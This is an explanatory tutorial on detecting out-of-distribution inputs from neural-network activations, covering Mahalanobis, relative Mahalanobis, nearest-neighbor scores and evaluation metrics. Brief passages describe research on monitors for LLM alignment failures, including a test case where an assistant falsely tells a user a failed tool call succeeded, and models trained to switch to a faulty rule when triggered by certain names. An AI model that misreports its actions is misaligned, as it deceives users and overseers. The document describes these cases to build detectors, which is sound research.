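# Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs from a Network's Activations: Mahalanobis, Nearest-Neighbor and Energy Scores

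## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. A neural network that sorts photographs of food into dishes will return a dish for any picture, even a selfie, because dishes are its only possible outputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives this example and a more serious one, in which a self-driving car should issue a warning and hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training data. An OOD detector helps identify such inputs by giving every input a number that measures how unusual it looks.

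Many detectors compute that number from the network's internal values. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input lies from the average of familiar inputs, and the nearest-neighbor score measures how far it lies from the closest familiar inputs. The energy score combines the network's raw outputs into one number. A very small network is enough to show what these scores measure.

### Inside a small classifier

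MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer network on it, with 256 neurons per layer. The network receives each image as a list of 784 pixel values. Each layer computes 256 weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting 256 numbers are the layer's activation vector (or feature vector) for the image, and they are the input to the next layer. The last layer before the class scores is called the penultimate layer. The network computes ten final weighted sums from its activations, one per digit, and these raw class scores are the logits.

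A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the ten logits z₁ … z₁₀ into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Suppose an image of a seven produces a logit of 6 for "7", 3 for "1" and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The exponentials are about 403 for "7", 20 for "1" and 1 for each of the others, and they sum to about 431. The network gives "7" a probability of 93.5% and "1" a probability of 4.7%.

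Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, split such a network at the penultimate layer into a feature extractor and a classification layer. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores use the feature extractor's activations, and the energy score uses the classification layer's logits.

### Out of which distribution?

An input is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a reference set, a collection of familiar inputs chosen for comparison. It is ID if it comes from the same source as the reference set and OOD if it comes from a different one.

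*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, defines OOD formally. One distribution is OOD relative to another if the regions that hold nearly all of its probability hold practically none of the other's. Photographs of cars are OOD in this sense for a dataset of labelled animals. In practice, researchers are less strict. They mostly go by where the data came from and accept some overlap. For example, a handwritten letter O and a handwritten zero can be identical, so a classifier that sees only the image cannot tell them apart.

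The reference set is usually the training data, and the question is whether the network has learned from anything like this input. The reference set can also be the inputs on which people have already tested the network, and the question is then whether anyone has checked what the network does on inputs like this one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) considers a case where only the second choice is available. A defender receives a finished model and knows nothing of its training data, but has a "trusted set" of examples on which the model behaves normally.

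The two choices can lead to opposite conclusions about whether an input is OOD, especially for language models, which train on enormous amounts of text. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built test conversations showing kinds of misbehavior absent from their safety monitors' training data. They acknowledge that some of these conversations are not OOD relative to the underlying model's original training text.

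A tested set also tends to be narrower than the range of inputs on which people want to rely on a model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), the reference set contains only easy questions, because in practice people may have trustworthy answers only for those. The test questions are all hard, so both normal and abnormal test cases differ from the reference set, and a detector that responded only to the increase in difficulty would flag them all.

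### New classes, changed appearance

A handwritten letter given to the digit classifier is an example of semantic shift, because its class was not in the training data. Digits chalked on a blackboard are an example of covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, using a bicycle that belongs to no known category as its example for semantic shift and familiar objects at night for covariate shift. Covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of images, but not P(y|x), the label that goes with a given image. Under semantic shift, the labels y have zero probability in training.

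Most OOD research aims to detect only semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025) counts covariate-shifted images as ID, arguing that a classifier should handle them, and Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that a blurry image of a dog should still count as a dog. But this choice depends on the application. The survey by Yang and colleagues gives the example of medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the model to refuse any input that deviates from the training conditions.

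It can also be unclear whether an input belongs to a new class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier with two classes, dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case "animal" is the right answer for a cat.

Researchers further divide OOD data by how closely it resembles the reference data, calling similar inputs near-OOD and clearly different ones far-OOD. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, links this distinction to the types of shift. Its near-OOD sets differ only in having new classes, while its far-OOD sets also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, the near-OOD sets in version 1.5 contain photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD sets contain digits,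 textures and scenery.

ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much of the visible world that Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to divide the test sets into "near" and "far" by content. They divided them by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard for detectors", so poor detector performance on the near sets is expected.

### From a score to a detector

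A detector compares an input's score with a chosen threshold, flagging every input that scores at or above it and accepting the rest. The sign convention varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues use a high score to mean OOD, while Li and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the Mahalanobis distance so that a high score means familiar. From here on, a higher score always means a more unusual input, regardless of the original paper's convention.

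Here are ten invented scores for the digit classifier.

| Image | Status | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
| clear 0 | ID | 1 |
| clear 3 | ID | 2 |
| clear 8 | ID | 3 |
| slanted 7 | ID | 4 |
| smudged 4 | ID | 7 |
| letter Z | near-OOD | 4 |
| letter B | near-OOD | 5 |
| letter K | near-OOD | 6 |
| photograph of a truck | far-OOD | 8 |
| random noise | far-OOD | 9 |

With the threshold at 5, the detector catches four of the five OOD images and misses the Z. It also flags the smudged 4, so the false alarm rate, the share of ID or harmless inputs that a detector flags, is one in five, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches the Z but also flags the slanted 7, which raises the false alarm rate to 40%.

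AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Five OOD and five ID images make 25 pairs. The Z outscores three digits and ties with one, which gives 3.5. The B and the K outscore four digits each, and the truck and the noise each outscore all five. The total is 3.5 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 21.5, so the AUROC is 21.5/25 = 0.86. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5.

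FPR95 fixes the threshold instead. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five digits, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just above 7. The detector then also accepts the Z, the B and the K, which gives an FPR95 of 60% even though the AUROC looked respectable. The smudged 4 causes most of these errors. If it had scored 3.5, the AUROC would be 0.98 and the FPR95 20%.

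"FPR" stands for false positive rate, so the meaning of FPR95 depends on which group counts as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their figure is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the ten scores, their definition gives 40% and the first gives 60%. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, it stays the same if one swaps the groups and flips the sign of the scores.

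Neither number is very informative unless the OOD set is named. The AUROC is 0.77 on the three letters alone and a perfect 1 on the truck and the noise. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the theoretical reason. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that the best possible score for telling two sources apart is the ratio of their probability densities at the input, here OOD over ID. A designer who has only a reference set does not know the OOD density, so every score built from that set alone is in this sense a guess about which OOD inputs will appear.

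The rarity of OOD inputs also matters, and AUROC doesn't account for it. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate raises about fifty false alarms for every true one, even if it catches every OOD input. Feng and colleagues set their thresholds so that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations trigger a flag. They also keep a separate set of harmless Swahili conversations to measure how often a detector flags inputs that are merely unfamiliar.

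### The maximum softmax probability

The standard baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top class. A low MSP suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. The baseline needs no reference set when it runs, apart from the data used to set the threshold. For the seven above, the MSP is 93.5%. The score is the negative of the MSP, to fit the sign convention.

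The MSP can be badly wrong as the probability that a prediction is correct. Their digit classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average MSP of 91%, and digits it misclassified an average of 86%. The MSP was much better at ranking inputs. It separated digits from that noise with an AUROC of 0.90, and correctly classified digits from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 0.97. This is possible because correctly classified digits tend to score even higher than noise or misclassified digits, so a threshold can help separate them.

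The baseline looks better on some metrics than on others. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested it on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using small photographs from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the baseline also accepted 34.7% of the OOD images. Their method, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before scoring it, cut this to 4.3%. Even so, Li and colleagues still count the MSP baseline among the most competitive scores.

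A network can assign high confidence to strange inputs partly because the softmax exponentiates the logits. Its output depends only on the differences between logits, and the odds of one class over another grow exponentially with the difference. A lead of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1, and a lead of 5 gives about 148 to 1. Doubling all the logits in the example of the seven raises its probability from 93.5% to 99.7% without changing the order of the classes.

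Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a common family of networks, overconfidence gets worse with distance from the training data. ReLU is a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is a linear function (plus a constant) inside each. As an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the logits change in proportion to the distance, so under very mild conditions the top class's lead grows without limit and its probability approaches 1 in almost every direction.

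The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values are bounded. It also does not cover the digit classifier that was highly confident on noise, which used a different activation function. Still, the proof shows that ordinary training does not guarantee that a standard classifier will become less confident as inputs get stranger.

### Three things a detector might be asked to find

So far, the detector's task has been to identify an input's source. Hendrycks and Gimpel already distinguished this from detecting whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Failure prediction ranks inputs by how likely the classifier's answer is to be wrong, whatever their source.

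*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between detecting a new source and detecting a wrong answer with a hypothetical classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data arguably comes from a different source, but the classifier may well get it right. The classifier may also mistake an ordinary bear from the familiar source for an ape. On a test of source detection, a detector scores better if it accepts that misclassified bear. The two targets coincide only for pictures of something else entirely, such as a house number, for which every answer the classifier can give is wrong.

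A detector's AUROC depends on what it is meant to detect, even when its scores stay the same. Suppose the classifier reads the smudged 4 in the table as a 9 and gets the other digits right. It then has six wrong answers (the smudged 4 and the five images that are not digits) and four right ones. Counting pairs gives 23.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for source detection. The AUROC rises because the smudged 4's high score, a false alarm in source detection, now correctly flags an error. Paplhám and colleagues point out more generally that the two tasks have different ideal scores, since the density ratio does not take the classifier's errors into account.

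For language models, a third target is whether the model behaves differently than it does on inputs that people have checked. In one of the test sets of Feng and colleagues, a call to an outside tool fails and the assistant tells the user that it succeeded. The monitors' training data contained only successful calls, all labelled safe. A classifier trained to spot unsafe conversations can miss such a case, while an OOD detector might flag it because the error message is new. But the detector would then also flag an honest report of the same error.

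A change in behavior does not always produce a wrong answer, either. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer as well as they could when a prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. On some questions the faulty rule gives the right answer. A detector of changed behavior should flag these cases, even though a detector of mistakes should not. Johnston and colleagues therefore fitted their detectors to activations from trusted examples of the normal behavior, and judged them by whether they gave higher scores when the model followed the faulty rule.

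## How does the Mahalanobis score work?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean of some data, in units of the data's own spread. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, prompted by the problem of comparing skulls by their measurements. For an activation vector h, a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

d²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

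The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries record how pairs of activations vary together.

For a layer with two uncorrelated activations, both with mean 0 and with variances of 4 and 0.25, the squared Mahalanobis distance reduces to h₁²/4 + h₂²/0.25. The point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0, 1.5) has 2.25/0.25 = 9. The first point is twice as far from the mean as the second in Euclidean distance, but half as far in Mahalanobis distance, at 1.5 standard deviations compared with 3.

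The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlations between activations. Suppose both activations have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then has a squared distance of about 1.05, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20. Each activation is one standard deviation from its mean in both cases, but the second combination almost never occurs in the data.

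There is another way to write the distance that helps to explain its successes and failures. Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors or principal components, along which the data are uncorrelated. If yᵢ is the point's position along direction i, measured from the mean, and λᵢ is the data's variance in that direction, then

d²(h) = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_D²/λ_D

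where D is the number of activations. A small deviation can therefore dominate the total if it lies in a direction where the data hardly vary.

### The recipe for a classifier

A classifier's penultimate activations tend to form one cluster per class, so the distance to a single overall mean looks like a crude measure. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the version that most later work starts from:

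1. Run the training images through the finished network and average the activation vectors of each class c, which gives a class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all these differences together.
3. For a new input, compute the squared distance to each class mean using the shared Σ, and take the smallest as the OOD score.

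score(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The network itself stays as it was. The detector needs class labels for the training data, but it needs no OOD examples.

### Gaussian classes and the softmax

The choice of Gaussian clusters with a shared covariance comes from a link to the softmax function. Suppose that the activation vectors of class c follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, and that the class makes up a share π_c of the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given h is proportional to

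π_c exp(−½ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c))

Multiplying out the exponent gives three terms:

−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, because all classes share Σ, so it cancels when one divides by the sum over classes. This leaves

P(c | h) = exp(w_cᵀh + b_c) / Σₖ exp(w_kᵀh + b_k)

with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. (The large Σₖ here is a sum over classes.) This is exactly a softmax over logits that are weighted sums of the activations.

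The cancelled term matters for OOD detection because it grows as h moves away from the origin. Suppose two equally common classes in one dimension have means −1 and +1 and variance 1. An input at h = 10 then has odds of e²⁰, about 485 million to one, in favour of the second class. Yet it fits neither class well, since its squared distance from even the nearer mean is 81, which is plainly abnormal. The odds don't reflect this because they depend only on the difference between the two squared distances.

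Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but the converse is false, because a softmax classifier fixes only the ratios between the class densities. Suppose one activation has density e⁻ʰ in class A and 2e⁻²ʰ in class B, for positive h. The log-odds of A over B are h − log 2, which is linear in h, so a softmax classifier fits the two classes perfectly even though neither is Gaussian. Lecture notes from NYU give the general rule that classes from any one exponential family (a broad group of distributions that includes the Gaussian) lead to the same softmax form.

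Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might" follow such Gaussians. To support this, they classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy. This is good evidence that the means and the shared covariance capture what separates the classes, but weaker evidence about how the density falls off far from every mean, which is what an OOD detector depends on.

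### The 2018 results and how much tuning helped them

Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as the OOD data. The table gives the share of SVHN images that each method detected while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images (100% minus the FPR95).

| Method | SVHN images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.90 |
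| Plain Mahalanobis score | 54.5% | 0.94 |
| with input perturbation | 92.3% | 0.98 |
| with layer combination | 91.5% | 0.98 |
| with both | 96.4% | 0.99 |

Input perturbation changes every pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction reduces the distance to the nearest class, before the final score is computed. In these experiments, this widened the gap between ID and OOD images. Layer combination computes the distance at several layers and adds the results using learned weights.

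Both additions need tuning. Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset on which they then tested the detector, which makes the headline result less impressive. The detector that caught 96.4% of house numbers had been tuned on house numbers labelled as OOD. Only the plain score, which caught 54.5%, needed no such tuning.

They also tried tuning on adversarial images, which are ID images changed slightly to fool the classifier, instead of OOD images. Some results barely changed. For example, with a different network trained on CIFAR-10, the catch rate on SVHN went from 90.8% to 89.6%. But for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the catch rate on SVHN fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, which was still about twice the softmax baseline's 20.3%.

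Tuning on the wrong OOD data can make the full method perform worse than chance. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned it for a CIFAR-100 ResNet using SVHN and tested it on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. The AUROC was 0.43, compared with 0.98 when they tuned it on LSUN itself.

These results are now out of date. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested the plain score on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, where it did worse than the maximum softmax probability on all three ID datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.88 against 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.67 against 0.79 on CIFAR-100, and 0.80 against 0.81 on ImageNet. A later improvement, which first rescales all activation vectors to the same length, raises the score's CIFAR-100 figure to 0.83.

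### Why the distance works

Kamoi and Kobayashi questioned the assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. A softmax classifier compares activation vectors with class weights mainly by their angle, so each class tends to stretch out from the centre in its own direction, and one matrix cannot describe them all. When they trained a digit classifier with a two-dimensional final layer, the fit was visibly poor, even though the score had worked well on larger networks.

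Their explanation is that the score draws on directions the classifier hardly uses. They split the 512 principal components of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's final activations into the 9 with the largest variance, which account for about 70% of the total variance, and the remaining 503. A simple classifier trained on the first 9 reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. One trained on the other 503 reached 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

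The pattern was the reverse for detecting SVHN. Distance along the 503 low-variance components had an AUROC of 0.94, as good as the full score, while distance along the top 9 had 0.88. The house numbers varied more than CIFAR-10 images along the low-variance components. The Mahalanobis formula divides by those small variances, which gives the extra variation a large weight. Euclidean distance, which doesn't divide by the variances, had an AUROC of 0.89.

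If this account is right, the class means should not matter much either. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which fits a single Gaussian to all the training vectors and ignores the labels. It matched the original score's AUROC of 0.94 on SVHN, and it stayed close to the original on most other pairs of datasets when they tuned both scores on that pair's OOD data. This weakens the softmax derivation as an explanation of the score's success, because a detector that doesn't model the classes did about as well.

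It also suggested combining the distance with a softmax-based score, since the two use different information. With one CIFAR-10 network tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, adding the score of Liang and colleagues raised the marginal distance's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.99. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the same addition lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.56. The combination usually helps, but it can still fail when the OOD data at test time differs from the OOD data used for tuning.

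### Relative Mahalanobis distance

SVHN's house numbers are far-OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) looked at near-OOD inputs, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and found almost the opposite of Kamoi and Kobayashi's result. The OOD images stood out along the 120 directions with the largest variance, while ID and OOD images had similar distances along the rest. The label-free marginal distance, which had done well on SVHN, had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

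Directions that carry no signal still make detection worse because they add noise. Ren and colleagues show this with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions. Two ID classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension, OOD points are centred on −3 and +3, and the standard deviation is 0.25 in every dimension. The other 1,023 dimensions have the same distribution for all groups. In the first dimension, an OOD point typically lies 2 units, or 8 standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other dimensions add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. As a result, the full distance has an AUROC of only 0.83, although the first dimension alone would separate the groups perfectly.

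Their remedy is to subtract a second distance:

RMD_c(h) = MD_c(h) − MD₀(h)

MD_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, as before. MD₀ is the squared distance to a background Gaussian, whose mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ are computed from all the training vectors regardless of label. The OOD score is the smallest RMD_c over all classes. For text, the background Gaussian can instead be fitted to a broader collection of documents.

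The subtraction amounts to comparing two probability densities. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −½ times the squared distance, plus a constant, so

log p_c(h) − log p₀(h) = −½ RMD_c(h) + constant

An input gets a high score when even the best-fitting class fits it poorly compared with the background. The background Gaussian is a rough substitute for the unknown OOD density in the ideal density ratio, because it is fitted to the ID data.

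In the simulation, the background and the classes are the same in 1,023 of the dimensions, so those dimensions cancel. In the first dimension, the background has a variance of 1.0625 and each class has a variance of 0.0625. A typical OOD point scores about 64 − 9/1.0625, or 55, and ID points score around 0. The AUROC rises to 1.

Because of this cancellation, the relative score misses some unusual inputs. The background covariance equals the shared class covariance plus the covariance of the class means. If we rescale the activations so that the shared covariance is equal in all directions, any deviation at right angles to the differences between class means adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out. Ten class means differ along at most nine directions, so the relative score of a ten-class classifier depends on at most nine numbers per input, however many activations the layer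 has. An input that is unusual only in other directions will get an ordinary score.

The relative score has not hurt far-OOD detection on the main benchmark, OpenOOD, though Kamoi and Kobayashi's findings might suggest otherwise. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) compared the two scores on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets. The relative score raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.69 to 0.83 on CIFAR-100, and left it at 0.93 on ImageNet.

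Ren and colleagues' near-OOD results depend heavily on how the network learned its features. The table gives AUROCs for some of these results. The DNA task is to tell whether a short sequence comes from a new class of bacteria, and the CLINC task is to tell whether a chatbot request fits any known purpose.

| Network | ID data and OOD data | Plain | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
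| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Trained from scratch | DNA, new bacteria | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pre-trained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | – |
| Pre-trained only | CLINC, other requests | 0.75 | 0.92 | – |
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | CLINC, other requests | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
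| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned | DNA, new bacteria | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The relative score gains most on networks that learned general features from large datasets and were not trained further on the task. Fine-tuning those networks on the ID classes removes most of the gain, except on DNA. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of the features that do not distinguish classes, which leaves less for the relative score to cancel. On networks trained from scratch, the relative score clearly beats the plain distance but only slightly beats the softmax baseline.

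The relative score was also steadier during training. On the DNA task, the plain score's AUROC reached 0.66 early on, then fell to 0.53 while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative score rose and levelled off along with the accuracy. A designer who picked the most accurate version of the network would therefore have picked one on which the plain score worked badly.

Linderman and colleagues justify the relative score in a second way, using a statistical model in which each new input may belong to a known cluster or start a new one. If the clusters are Gaussian and share a covariance, the log-odds that an input belongs to a known cluster closely track the relative score when the classes are large and their means are widely spread compared with the scatter within each class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two scores had almost identical AUROCs.

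Kim and Yoon compare an image's distances to all the class means. An ID image tends to lie close to one mean and far from the others, while an OOD image has a less distinct nearest class, so its distances vary less. Adding a term for the variance of these distances to the plain score raised its average AUROC on ImageNet from 0.80 to 0.87. The variance alone reached 0.60.

### Estimating the covariance from few examples

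All these scores need the inverse of a large covariance matrix. With 768 activations, a common size for language models, the matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. An estimate from n examples has a rank of at most n − 1, so it can capture variation in at most that many directions. With fewer examples than activations, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, and the matrix has no inverse.

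A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which leaves out the directions with zero variance. An input that deviates in one of those directions then gets no penalty, although the deviation may be the best evidence that it is unusual. With only slightly more examples than activations, the inverse can be computed but is unreliable. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) explains that the covariance estimate is stable only when the examples far outnumber the activations.

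Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, showed how much a poor covariance estimate worsens detection. They fine-tuned a language model with 768 activations to sort chatbot requests by purpose, using five examples per class and 60 in total. With a covariance estimated from those 60 examples, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.85. Recomputing the covariance from about 30,000 examples, without changing the network, raised the AUROC to 0.99, which shows that the network's features were already good enough. Most of the gain came with the first 400 examples, when the covariance matrix still had no inverse, so a usable estimate evidently does not have to cover every direction.

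Shrinkage is the standard remedy when more examples are not available. It mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average of the estimated variances, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. Any α above zero gives every direction a positive variance, so the inverse exists. In the opening example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, the average is 2.125. With α = 0.1 the variances become 3.81 and 0.44, and the squared distances change from 2.25 and 9 to about 2.4 and 5.1. The second distance is still larger, but the low-variance direction has much less influence.

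At α = 1 the score ranks inputs in the same order as Euclidean distance. *COMBOOD* (2026) describes the same transition for a variant that adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α with a formula that minimises the expected squared error of the whole matrix. The formula isn't designed for OOD detection, but in tests by Talur and colleagues it worked about as well as a fixed α of 0.1.

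Those tests, with α = 0.1, show where shrinkage helps. ROSTD, SNIPS and CLINC150 are collections of requests to chatbots and voice assistants.

| Task | Training examples | AUROC, plain estimate | AUROC, shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad classes | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS, 5 classes | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| CLINC150, 150 classes | 750 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
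| CLINC150, 150 classes | 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The gain disappears as the number of examples approaches and then exceeds 768, the number of activations. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also reports that shrinkage made little difference to an image detector. Talur and colleagues found that a cruder fix, keeping only the variances and setting all correlations to zero, did nearly as well as shrinkage, with AUROCs within about 0.005 on every task with five examples per class.

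Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions first, which makes the covariance matrix much easier to invert. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) keeps only enough principal components to retain 99.5% of the variance, which removed up to 90% of the dimensions. But this discards the kind of low-variance directions in which Kamoi and Kobayashi found the far-OOD signal, so it may make far-OOD inputs harder to detect even when it does no harm for near-OOD ones.

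More training data does not improve the covariance estimate if the data are misleading. A few outlying training vectors can stretch the estimated covariance towards a region where OOD inputs lie. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how this makes those inputs look closer to the training data than they are.

The Mahalanobis score also assumes that all classes share one covariance. Linderman and colleagues tested this assumption on ImageNet, using the 768 activations of a vision transformer. They compared the differences between class covariances with those that chance alone would produce if the true covariances were equal. The measured differences were systematically larger, so the assumption is false for that network.

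Dropping it brings two complications. First, distances to classes with different covariances are not directly comparable, because a very spread-out class is "close" to almost everything. To penalise spread, one has to add the logarithm of the covariance's determinant to the squared distance. Suppose a point lies 2 units from the mean of a class with variance 1, and 10 units from the mean of a class with variance 100. The squared Mahalanobis distances are 4 and 1, which favours the second class. Adding the penalties of 0 and 4.6 gives totals of 4 and 5.6, so the first class fits better.

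The second is again a shortage of data, since a thousand classes now need about 295 million covariance entries in total. Linderman and colleagues therefore pull each class's covariance towards the shared one, by an amount learned from the data. This raised the near-OOD AUROC from the relative score's 0.90 to 0.91 on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 0.80 to 0.71 on ImageNet. A version that gives each class its own variances but no correlations reached 0.81 on ImageNet, though its far-OOD AUROC was 0.91, slightly below the relative score's 0.93. When there are many classes, a shared covariance that is wrong but well estimated can therefore work better than separate covariances that are more accurate in principle but badly estimated.

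## How does the nearest-neighbor score work?

The nearest-neighbor score does without a covariance matrix, because it fits no distribution at all. The detector keeps the activation vectors of the reference inputs and measures how far a new input lies from the closest of them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set out the standard recipe:

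1. Run the reference inputs, usually the training data, through the finished network and take the penultimate activation vector h of each.
2. Divide every vector by its own length, so that z = h/‖h‖, and store the results.
3. Compute z for a new input in the same way and measure its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
4. Take the k-th smallest of these distances as the OOD score.

score(h) = r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

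Here z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest stored vector. The threshold is typically set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so choosing it requires no OOD examples.

### Two clusters and the gap between them

Suppose the reference vectors form two equal clusters in a plane, centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a variance of 0.1 in both coordinates. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has its mean at the origin. The origin therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the lowest possible, although no reference vector lies near it. The centre of either cluster has a squared distance of 9/9.1, or about 1, so it is scored as more unusual than the origin.

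Nearest-neighbor distance correctly separates the origin from both clusters. In raw distance, without step 2, the origin lies about 3 from the stored points. If each cluster has a hundred stored points, a new member of either cluster typically lies within 0.1 of one.

Class-wise Gaussians would also solve this case if the clusters were two labelled classes, because the origin's squared Mahalanobis distance to either class mean would be 9/0.1 = 90. But they would fail if both clusters belonged to one class, as might happen with sevens written with and without a crossbar.

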